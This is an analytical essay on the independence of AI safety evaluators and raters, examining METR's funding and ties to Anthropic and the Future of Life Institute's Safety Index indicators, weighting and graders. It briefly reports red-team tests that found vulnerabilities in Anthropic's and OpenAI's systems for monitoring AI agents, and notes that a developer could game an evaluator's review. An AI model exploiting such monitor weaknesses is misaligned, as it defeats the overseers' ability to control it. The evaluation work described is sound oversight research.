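The weakest link in Bass's argument is the one between Moskovitz's foundation and METR. METR names more than a dozen funders on its website, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient appears. Moskovitz's money could still reach METR, because the list is incomplete and some of the money comes through pooled funds with many donors. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also appears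 to have recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. But that was before Moskovitz donated the shares, and it is about 2% of the roughly $71 million in new commitments that METR announced in August 2026.

Protos doubles that $71 million to reach "annualized funding commitments of $142M". This probably overstates METR's yearly income, because donors often commit money for several years at once.

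A direct gift to METR would appear in Good Ventures' tax filings or Coefficient's grants archive. If METR is in neither, any of their money that reaches it must pass through an intermediary, which would have a say in whether the funding continued.

The same funding page contains better leads than the one Bass followed. On it, METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes much of Tallinn's giving, for its recommendations. The page also lists Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt took part in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that later bought Anthropic shares. So METR does receive support from people with probable stakes in Anthropic, but the page gives no amounts. Comparing a rater's donors with a company's investors takes about an hour and works for any rater that names its donors.

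Bass's prediction that METR's funders would fail along with Anthropic doesn't hold for most of the list. Pew's money came originally from an oil fortune and Packard's from Hewlett-Packard, and a government agency does not depend on one company's shares. The argument is much stronger for Tarbell. Protos found $3.7 million in Coefficient grants to it, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient provided most of its funding as of 2025, though it says that donors do not control its reporting. (Tarbell publishes Transformer, the site that discloses its funder within the article.)

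El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, questioned, like Bass, METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so readers should also ask which AI companies he or his firm has invested in and whether any of them competes with Anthropic. A critic's interests don't make his facts wrong, but they can explain why he looked for these facts and not others.

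#### Has METR gone easy on Anthropic?

A donor's shares matter only if they change what METR finds. Research on financial auditors gives some reason to worry that they could. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites evidence that financial dependence, equity stakes and later jobs with a client all bias auditors toward management. Its main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. But these are direct ties. An auditor who wants to keep a client's fees has a much stronger motive to flatter it than one whose donor's foundation owns shares in the client, so the research shows little about how strongly Bass's tie would affect METR's findings.

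METR's own publications are better evidence. A March 2026 report in METR's *Updates* describes how a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR thus published unwelcome results about both companies after similar tests, which one would not expect if it were protecting Anthropic. The comparison is rough, since the systems and teams differed and counts of vulnerabilities do not show how serious they were.

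METR has been gentler in its overall conclusions. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own systems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized METR as questioning the methodology of one such report while affirming that the risk was low. An honest reviewer could reach that verdict, but a mildly biased one would too, because criticism of methods harms a company much less than a finding that its systems are dangerous. METR has acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that a developer determined to game its review could do so.

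The evidence therefore counts against the claim that METR hides bad news about Anthropic, but it can't rule out slight leniency on the questions that matter most. A stronger test would be to give the same risk report to METR and to a second evaluator with no Anthropic shareholders among its donors, have each reach its conclusions without seeing the other's, and then compare them.

### Vetoes, job offers and friendships

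Other ties between METR and Anthropic are shorter than the one through Moskovitz, and probably more dangerous.

Until recently, one of these ties was Anthropic's power to block publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed some wording and clarifications but none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but no donor has power comparable to a veto. An evaluator who expects a veto may soften the text in advance, and a company can use one to keep a harsh review from being published at all.

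In October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, has a lower tier of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

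Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but it leaves open how much stock an evaluator's donors may own. Anthropic also still chooses its evaluators. The newsletter writer SE Gyges considers this fatal, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and too few staff for the job. Gyges's objection would apply even if Moskovitz had never bought a share. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field, where evaluators have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies.

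Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosing them doesn't make its staff less reluctant to embarrass a friend.

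Future employment is another problem, because many evaluators have skills that AI companies pay extremely well for. Bak-Coleman found that the rules meant to protect evaluators' independence barely deal with this. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1, whose checklist asks whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Somebody who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

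Bak-Coleman's clearest example comes from METR's review of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. One evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job while working on the review, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures section of its review as the source. The transparency index team handled Klyman's move to Google somewhat better, since a colleague independently reviewed his work. Taking the METR evaluator off the review once the talks began would have been safer still.

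He also criticizes AEF-1 for letting evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, the gap that the Moskovitz dispute exposed. AEF-1 is also lenient about ownership by competitors. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

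### The effect of Anthropic's listing

These ties are likely to multiply. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was seeking to list its shares as soon as November at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, though the article called that figure uncertain. A 0.8% stake would be worth $16 billion at that valuation.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. That would be worth $48 billion at May's valuation. The company will own the fund, which may make large gifts to nonprofits. A rater that refuses developers' money should refuse the fund's gifts too.

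Gifts from individuals will be harder to classify. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer cites a Forbes estimate that each owns about 1.8% of the company, which would make their combined pledges worth about $97 billion at May's valuation. Some of that money will probably go to safety groups. METR's ban applies to employees of AI companies, but it is less clear whether it covers a founder who has left the company or who gives to a pooled fund that chooses the recipients. To close this gap, raters could ask each pooled fund how much of its money comes from current and former shareholders of the companies they grade, and publish the answer next to the grades.

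A listing could also weaken some existing ties. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a foundation may have to keep a concentrated stake. Once Anthropic trades publicly and any temporary ban on sales by early investors ends, Moskovitz's foundation can sell its shares and buy something else. If it keeps most of them, its future giving will depend on Anthropic by choice.

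## Checking the rater's campaigns and the graders' affiliations

A rater can have a non-financial stake in its grades. If it campaigns for new laws or for a halt to some kinds of AI research, it benefits from grades that help the campaign. FLI has such a stake because it wants governments to prohibit the most ambitious project of several companies it grades.

To check whether a rater's campaign affects its scorecard, a reader can list what the rater publicly asks companies and governments to do, then mark each indicator on which a company could raise its grade by agreeing with the rater. Many of the marked indicators will be reasonable anyway. Suppose a rater campaigns for a law that would make developers report serious accidents. If it checks whether a developer reports its accidents, it is grading conduct that matters whether or not the law passes, but if it checks whether the developer's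 chief executive has endorsed the bill, it is grading an opinion. The reader can then work out how much of the overall score depends on the marked indicators.

### FLI's campaigns

In 2023, FLI published an open letter that asked developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. According to Gizmodo, more than 33,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but the companies carried on.

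FLI released a much shorter letter on 22 October 2025. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The letter's website, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, counts 71,390 signatures. It also gives an FLI address for corrections, and FLI's press release, by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, announces that FLI launched the initiative. (FLI's website dates that release March 2026, five months after the event.)

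The press release is also a small example of how campaigning can distort poll results. In a poll FLI published alongside the Statement, 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which would count people with no opinion as opponents. The 64% is a much better measure of support for what the Statement demands.

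The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also lobbies for legislation. In its *Annual Report 2024*, FLI takes some credit for the EU's AI Act and says its American work that year centered on SB 1047, a California safety bill for the most advanced models, which the governor vetoed. It has promoted a treaty on autonomous weapons and run a campaign to ban deepfakes. In February 2026 it started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation called Protect What's Human, followed by a Pro-Human AI Declaration and a one-day assembly of leaders and advocates in Washington.

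The Index is part of FLI's policy work. FLI reports on it in the policy chapter of its annual report, and says that its policy team works through "research and advocacy". In their opening letter, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, wrote that events had proved FLI right in saying that voluntary commitments were inadequate, and mentioned the first Index's poor grades in the next sentence. FLI also states on pages across its website, such as *Past volunteers*, that companies are developing frontier AI in an "unsafe and unaccountable manner", so an Index full of As would have embarrassed it.

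### Where the campaigns overlap with the criteria

Five of the 37 indicators match something FLI campaigns for. The percentages give equal weight to the indicators within each domain, which FLI does not require its graders to do.

| FLI campaign | Matching indicator | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Endorsement of the October 2025 Statement | 1.7% |
| AI safety laws | Company's record on AI safety regulation | 1.7% |
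| EU AI Act | Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 1.7% |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Military use of AI | 1.9% |
| Ban on deepfakes | Watermarking | 1.9% |

Together they carry just under 9% of the overall score. Most of them would make sense to somebody who had never heard of FLI or its campaigns. For example, a watermark helps people recognize a fake picture, and a company that signs the EU code takes on actual duties.

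The indicator on regulation is harder to defend as a measure of safety, since a company can test its models thoroughly and sincerely believe that a particular bill is badly written. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) best reason for including it is that lobbying can show that a company's statements about safety are insincere. FLI reports that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public about safety while their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation conflict with those reassurances.

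Military use is the most political of the five. People who think democracies need AI weapons would not accept that selling to an army makes a developer less safe, although they might accept the part of the indicator that covers safeguards. Because the indicator is new, it can also distort comparisons with earlier editions. If graders gave OpenAI an F for military use and weighted the nine indicators in that domain equally, leaving out the military indicator would raise OpenAI's overall score by about 0.04, enough to restore the C+ it had in the winter.

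No indicator specifically covers the 2023 pause letter, but one of the recommendations resembles it. FLI tells Anthropic and Google DeepMind to return to their earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. An FLI supporter would naturally want this, but the companies made those promises themselves, and any rater could mark down a developer for dropping one.

### The two indicators about FLI itself

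Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern a company's dealings with FLI: whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement and whether it answered FLI's survey. With equal weights, they make up 3.3% of the overall score (2/10 of one-sixth). FLI groups them with reporting to the G7, signing the EU code, and signing the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, three other voluntary steps that were all set up by governments or the EU.

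#### Endorsing the Statement

The chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed the Statement. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. FLI found no signatories at the other five companies.

The grading sheet describes the Statement as an open letter with a broad coalition of supporters and explains why endorsing it matters, but it doesn't mention that FLI launched it. Graders who follow AI policy would know this, but ordinary readers of the Index probably would not, so they would have no reason to suspect that FLI was giving credit for agreeing with FLI.

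A 1.7% share can change a company's grade because several companies are very close to a grade boundary. Raising one of these indicators from an F to an A adds about 0.07 to the overall score (4.0 divided by 60), while Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B- and OpenAI is 0.02 short of a C+. If graders weighted the indicators equally and gave no credit for employees' signatures, Anthropic's leaders could therefore have earned the company a B- by signing FLI's letter, without changing how it tests or protects its models.

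The best argument for the indicator is that publicly supporting a ban on superintelligence contradicts a developer's business plan and makes it harder for the developer to build superintelligence later. However, Z.ai's results suggest that a signature is weak evidence of a developer's practice. Z.ai got an F for existential safety, and the report describes its habit of leaving the matter to the Chinese government as "complete passivity".

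#### Answering the survey

The five companies that answered FLI's survey also have the five highest overall scores. This could have several causes. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and their answers give graders evidence that they could not find elsewhere. Answering itself also earns credit.

FLI's analysis of whistleblowing policies shows how much survey answers can affect a company's score. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, so FLI relied on its survey answers and gave the policy 5.6 out of 10. Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish their policies, got 5.7 and 5.4. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the questions on whistleblowing, and got 0. FLI's own team produced these scores by rating each policy on 29 items, then gave them to the graders. The grades are therefore less independent of FLI than the phrase "independent review panel" suggests.

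xAI answered in earlier editions but not in this one, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. The lost credit for answering explains little of this. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F, which means that its score fell by at least 0.35, and the indicator could account for at most about a fifth of that. It may still have decided the letter, because xAI is only 0.05 short of a D-.

Rewarding a company for answering questions is reasonable, since FLI publishes the answers and everybody can use them. But a company may decline because it objects to helping an organization that campaigns to ban its main project, and graders can't distinguish that from secrecy. FLI could solve this by still using the survey answers as evidence but dropping the separate credit for taking part. It could also publish each company's score with and without the Statement, so that readers could see whether the Statement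 changed a grade.

### The seven graders

FLI says it chose its graders for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". The table lists each grader's positions, as given in FLI's biographies and other public sources, and any ties to FLI apart from the grading.

| Grader | Main post | Advocacy or advisory role | Other tie to FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | University of Montreal | Founder of Evitable, an advocacy nonprofit | None established |
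| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin-Madison | None listed | None established |
| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal | None listed | None established |
| Sneha Revanur | Encode | Founder and president of Encode, an advocacy group | Grant to Encode, joint campaigns |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Signed the Superintelligence Statement | Helped FLI publicize the Statement |
| Robert Trager | University of Oxford | Advises governments and industry leaders | None established |
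| Yi Zeng | Renmin University of China | Heads an AI safety institute in Beijing | None established |

"None established" is a weak finding because FLI says on its *2025 Grants* page that it lists only some of its grants to institutions there. Many others went through competitions that have their own pages. A thorough check would include searching those pages for each professor, starting with the research grants that Musk's seed money paid for.

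Sneha Revanur has the clearest financial tie to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *Encode* (2025), a page in FLI's grants database, records $250,000 in general support for her organization. The two groups also published a joint letter in October 2023 calling for three US policies on AI, and worked together on the deepfakes campaign. None of this is improper, since like-minded nonprofits often fund each other. But Encode may want another grant, which gives Revanur a reason to please FLI, and her biography in the Index doesn't mention the money.

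Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed the Superintelligence Statement and defended it in FLI's press release, asking whether requiring adequate safety measures was "too much to ask". If he graded Information Sharing, he was judging whether companies had endorsed a letter he had signed.

Russell may also have a financial tie to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI lists the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as a grantee, and Russell has been the association's president. A reader should check the size and date of the grant, and the dates of his term, before treating this as a tie like Revanur's. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists him among FLI's leadership and staff, but this is poor evidence that he currently holds a post there, because the same list includes Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018.

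**David Krueger** is a professor and the founder of Evitable. Fortune (2026) quoted him in that role in an article about proposals to slow AI development. He was a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests developers' models. According to his biography, he initiated a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement whose signatories want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

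Four of the seven graders, including Li, Russell and Zeng, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, but this doesn't show that they are hostile to developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head the three top-scoring companies, signed it too.

**Robert Trager**, who joined the panel for this edition, directs Oxford's AI governance initiative. FLI writes in his biography that he regularly advises industry leaders, but does not name them. This advisory work could matter more than any campaign. If one of those leaders runs a company in the Index, Trager has a tie to a graded developer, which is the kind of conflict FLI says it avoided. If they all work elsewhere, FLI could settle the question by saying so.

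**Yi Zeng** leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a city-designated key laboratory for AI safety. Neither post ties him to a particular company, but a reader might wonder how freely someone in his position can criticize Chinese developers. His marks would help answer that, but they are confidential.

Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj are academics whose biographies list no advocacy group. Maharaj and Krueger both belong to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, so the panel has fewer home institutions than graders.

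FLI's claim that the graders have no conflicts is therefore defensible only if it means conflicts of interest involving the companies, and even then Trager's advisory work needs explaining. In the ordinary sense, a $250,000 grant from FLI to a grader's organization is a conflict of interest. For this edition, FLI changed its survey to ask companies about their outside evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence, and it could answer the same questions about its own graders.

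The effect is probably modest. If Revanur had graded every company a full letter too low in every domain, each company's overall score would be about 0.14 lower and the ranking would not change. A grudge against one company would do more harm, because only that company's score would drop. So it is also worth checking whether a grader's organization has sued a graded developer or fought it over a bill.

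### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift very likely still pays for most of FLI's work, publicly distanced himself from its politics in March 2026. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he recalls that FLI won him over with a plan to address biological, nuclear and AI risks and to promote peace and better public reasoning. He thinks FLI has since turned to cultural and political action.

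Buterin fears that large, well-funded political campaigns produce backlash and solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". Governments might ban open-source AI, or choose one approved company to develop it. He also thinks training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weak safeguard, because people can easily get around it. He prefers technology that helps society defend itself, and has put about $40 million into research on secure hardware and systems.

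According to Buterin, FLI justified the change by saying that advanced AI was closer than it had been in 2021 and that somebody had to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets. Aguirre made a related case for campaigning when FLI launched the Superintelligence Statement. He said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity for its consent, and that FLI had asked and found that people thought the race was unacceptable. His argument is strongest where the companies also lobby, because they would face less opposition if FLI stayed out of politics.

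Buterin has no obvious wish to protect the graded companies, so his complaint is good evidence that FLI's political turn is real and not a story that developers invented. He did not accuse FLI of misgrading anybody, and his complaint does not bear on the Index's accuracy. FLI gives credit for benchmarks that include appropriate refusals and for stopping users from removing a model's safeguards. Somebody who shares Buterin's view of safeguards could agree with every fact on those grading sheets and still think that FLI was rewarding the wrong things.

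### Does campaigning disqualify a rater?

The case against letting campaigners grade companies starts with how much the rater controls. FLI chooses the indicators, collects the evidence and recruits the experts before any grader sees a company, and it also writes the headlines. It has already stated its view of the industry publicly, and poor grades support its demand for regulation. Its choices could therefore bias the results even if the graders are honest.

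The case for letting advocates grade AI companies is that people with no opinion about AI safety rarely spend years grading it. Reporters Without Borders campaigns for press freedom and also ranks countries on it, and many people find its index useful. An advocate's opinion may also come from the evidence, since someone who studies these companies closely and concludes that they are careless has good reason both to mark them down and to campaign against them. FLI's politics are at least visible, so readers can allow for them, which they can't do with a rater that hides its views.

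FLI's position has also become more mainstream. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. FLI notes that the companies attached heavy conditions, such as verified agreement from rivals in several countries. Even so, graders who want a pause no longer disagree with every company they grade.

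Separating the possible biases makes the dispute easier to settle. An advocate for a halt has a reason to grade every company low, which would lower all the scores together. An investor, or a director such as Jaan Tallinn who owns shares in a developer, has a reason to grade that company high and its competitors low, which would change the ranking.

The ranking does not appear to reflect FLI's campaigns. The top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are racing to build the systems that FLI wants to ban, and none of their leaders signed the Statement. Z.ai's chief executive did sign, and his company got a D-. Musk signed the 2023 letter and once gave FLI money, and xAI got an F. FLI's politics could still affect close scores, such as the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, where Z.ai had both the signature and the survey in its favor.

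General harshness is harder to rule out. The nine overall scores average 1.27, a high D. Raters that don't campaign for a halt have also given low marks. The average company got barely half marks in the White House commitments study and fewer in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. But those studies covered different companies and conduct, so they can't show whether FLI's graders were half a letter too strict. A better test would be to give FLI's grading sheets, with company names removed where possible, to experts who oppose a pause and compare their marks with the published ones.

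Grading every company too harshly by the same amount would still make the grades less informative, because no grade is lower than an F. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety. If the graders were too strict there, they may have hidden real differences between those six.

How much this matters depends on how a reader uses the grades. A company choosing between two AI suppliers can mostly ignore general harshness, since it affects both. A legislator who cites the Index to show that the whole industry is failing is relying on the overall level of the grades, which FLI's campaigning makes doubtful, and should check the evidence in the grading sheets before quoting the letter grades.

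## Identifying what a scorecard counts as safety

People mean different things by AI safety. A parent may want to know whether a chatbot would discourage a depressed teenager from getting help, while a biosecurity official wants to know whether the same model could help somebody make a virus. A rater has to decide how much each concern counts. The scorecard's list of indicators usually shows that decision better than the rater's own description of the scorecard.

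The Future of Life Institute writes that its Current Harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", but the domain also includes watermarking, privacy settings and military contracts. It describes Governance & Accountability as a measure of how openly companies share information, although the four indicators there deal with company structure and whistleblowers. A reader can avoid this problem by going through the indicators one at a time with three questions:

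1. Which harm does it concern? Catastrophic harm would kill very many people or leave humans unable to control an AI system. Present harm already happens to people today. Some indicators, such as those on whistleblowers, could help with either.
2. What do graders look at? They may judge text (a policy, pledge or public statement), an activity (such as running a test or building a safeguard) or an outcome (what a model did, or what happened to somebody).
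3. What earns the credit? Disclosure means giving outsiders information. Conduct covers everything else a company does, including how its models behave and which commitments it makes.

### Sorting FLI's 37 indicators

Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. If graders also weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each indicator in a four-indicator domain would count for 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten in Information Sharing would count for 1.7%. The table gives the implied weight per indicator for each domain.

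Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools or more computing time. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without help from AI.

| Indicator | Harm | Graders look at | Credit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk Assessment (2.8% each)** | | | |
| Dangerous capability tests | Catastrophic | Activity | Conduct |
| Explanation of elicitation | Catastrophic | Text | Disclosure |
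| Human uplift trials | Catastrophic | Activity | Conduct |
| Independent review of tests | Catastrophic | Activity | Conduct |
| Outside testing before release | Catastrophic | Activity | Conduct |
| Bug bounties | Either | Activity | Conduct |
| **Current Harms (1.9% each)** | | | |
| HELM Safety benchmark | Present | Outcome | Conduct |
| HELM AIR benchmark | Present | Outcome | Conduct |
| TrustLLM benchmark | Present | Outcome | Conduct |
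| Center for AI Safety benchmarks | Either | Outcome | Conduct |
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | Either | Activity | Conduct |
| Watermarking | Present | Activity | Conduct |
| User privacy | Present | Activity | Conduct |
| Major incidents and response | Present | Outcome | Conduct |
| Military use | Present | Activity | Conduct |
| **Safety Frameworks (4.2% each)** | | | |
| Risk identification | Catastrophic | Text | Conduct |
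| Risk analysis and evaluation | Catastrophic | Text | Conduct |
| Risk treatment | Catastrophic | Text | Conduct |
| Risk governance | Catastrophic | Text | Conduct |
| **Existential Safety (4.2% each)** | | | |
| Existential safety strategy | Catastrophic | Text | Conduct |
| Internal monitoring and control | Catastrophic | Activity | Conduct |
| Technical safety research | Catastrophic | Activity | Conduct |
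| Support for outside research | Catastrophic | Activity | Conduct |
| **Governance & Accountability (4.2% each)** | | | |
| Company structure and mandate | Either | Text | Conduct |
| Openness of whistleblowing policy | Either | Text | Disclosure |
| Quality of whistleblowing policy | Either | Text | Conduct |
| Whistleblowing track record | Either | Outcome | Conduct |
| **Information Sharing (1.7% each)** | | | |
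| Published system prompts | Either | Text | Disclosure |
| Published behavior rules | Either | Text | Disclosure |
| Reporting to the G7 | Either | Text | Disclosure |
| Signing the EU code | Either | Text | Conduct |
| Signing the Seoul commitments | Catastrophic | Text | Conduct |
| Answering FLI's survey | Either | Text | Disclosure |
| Endorsing the Superintelligence Statement | Catastrophic | Text | Conduct |
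| Incident reporting | Either | Text | Disclosure |
| Openness about extreme risks | Catastrophic | Text | Disclosure |
| Engagement on safety regulation | Either | Activity | Conduct |

The totals are:

| Category | Indicators | Implied share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | 16 | 52.2% |
| Present harm | 7 | 13.0% |
| Either | 14 | 34.8% |
| Text | 18 | 51.1% |
| Activity | 13 | 35.5% |
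| Outcome | 6 | 13.4% |
| Disclosure | 8 | 16.9% |
| Conduct | 29 | 83.1% |

Catastrophic harm has about twice as many indicators as present harm but four times the weight. This is because Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety have only four indicators each, all about catastrophe. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, outside testers sometimes try ordinary jailbreaks as well as checking whether a model will help with weapons. But even if all 14 indicators marked "either" counted as present harm, catastrophic harm would still make up slightly more than half the score.

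Some of the implied weights are also odd. How openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy is worth 4.2%, more than twice the 1.9% for its record of major incidents, where FLI lists the lawsuits over users' suicides.

Only 13% of the score depends on outcomes. A rater concerned with catastrophe has to judge mostly plans and precautions, because nobody can count the attacks that a good test prevented, and waiting for a bad outcome would defeat the purpose. Present harms leave more evidence, so a rater concerned mainly with them could rely much more on outcomes.

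Disclosure counts for far more than its 17% share, because graders learn about a company's conduct mostly from what it publishes. In its sheet on dangerous capability tests, FLI entered "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral in every risk category. A company that had tested its model thoroughly and kept the results private would get the same entry. FLI acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

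### Where the real weights differ

Equal weighting is only a baseline, since graders can emphasize what they like within a domain, as they clearly did in Current Harms. xAI's model matched Google DeepMind's on three of the four sets of benchmarks and beat it on the fourth, but Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F. If a C counts as 2.0 and an F as 0, equal weighting would produce that gap only if Google DeepMind got an A and xAI an F on more than four of the five remaining indicators. Even if xAI had only just missed a D-, this would have to happen on about three. Graders more likely gave heavy weight to incidents. They criticized xAI because its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of children and "nudified" photographs of real people.

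However, graders can't change the weight of a whole domain. Suppose Tarn earns an A in five domains and an F in Current Harms. On FLI's scale, an F means widespread failures and "serious harms uncontrolled". Tarn's overall score would still be 3.33, a B+, and it would be the same if the F were in Existential Safety instead.

A rater's grading scale can also include criteria that its indicators do not. All six Risk Assessment indicators concern how well a company looks for dangers, but an A on FLI's scale for that domain also requires "no serious harm potential". If Tarn tested its model very well and found that it could help someone build a biological weapon, one grader might reward the testing and another might mark Tarn down for the result.

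### FLI's reasons for its choices

FLI grades companies on their strategy for existential risk, though it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this. It does so because it considers such planning a pressing need, and cites a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers who share that view.

FLI slightly overstates how much the other frameworks omit. The EU's code of practice requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. FLI goes further by grading companies on their strategy for systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The researchers' warning is a good reason to grade this strategy, but not enough to determine whether the grade should count for a sixth of the score, a third or a twentieth.

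FLI is frank about the weakness of its Current Harms domain. One grader called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and FLI agrees that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the damage. It lists several harms that are hard to measure or to trace to one company:

- psychosis associated with AI use, self-harm and wrongful deaths
- people losing the habit of thinking for themselves
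- effects on education
- concentration of power
- environmental costs

FLI plans to cover more of these in later editions, and both indicators it added this year are in this domain. Until then, the domain's grades are probably too generous to companies whose products cause harms that nobody has documented.

### How other raters define safety

SaferAI treats safety as risk management, as other hazardous industries practice it. A company should identify what could go wrong, decide how much risk it will accept, turn that into measurable thresholds, reduce the risk and put someone in charge of managing it. On this view, a developer whose models have never hurt anyone can still score badly if it can't say when it would stop.

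Which harms count depends on what companies put in their frameworks, and most of those harms are very large. Anthropic's compliance framework gives more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage as examples. OpenAI's covers the deaths of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One person's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would fall far below either threshold.

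AI Lab Watch is narrower and looks only at how well companies work to avert catastrophe. It does not claim to cover privacy or discrimination, so leaving them out is not a flaw.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether outsiders can find out what a developer does. A developer can earn as much credit for honestly describing a bad practice as for describing a good one. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 is therefore good evidence that outsiders can examine how it builds its models, but weak evidence that the models are harmless.

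FLI averages all three ideas with benchmarks and whistleblowing. Its score covers more than any of the others, but it's harder to say what the average measures.

### Discrimination, labor and surveillance

Researchers who study AI's current harms have long objected to FLI's priorities. When FLI published its pause letter in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it dwelt on hypothetical risks. They wanted attention on the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

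The Index gives discrimination little weight. Discrimination is one of five tests in HELM Safety and one of six dimensions in TrustLLM, where it is called fairness, and these two components make up about 0.7% of the overall score. (HELM AIR's 314 risk categories may add a little.) Fairness was also the lowest of the six TrustLLM dimensions for seven of the eight developers with results, and all eight scored between 0.30 and 0.43 out of 1 on it.

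Google DeepMind's reported HELM average of 0.87 is correct only if its model's score of 0.00 on the discrimination test is left out. Including that score would lower the average to 0.70, the second-lowest of the eight. The zero is probably a technical fault, because the test accepts only exactly matching answers and even random guessing should do better. Leaving it out is defensible, but FLI gave graders no explanation on the sheet.

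None of the 37 indicators concerns labor, either the conditions of people who label training data or the jobs that AI replaces. FLI's list of harms it hopes to cover also omits jobs. Some official accounts of AI safety do include them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary of an international review of the evidence, lists risks to the labor market among the systemic risks of AI.

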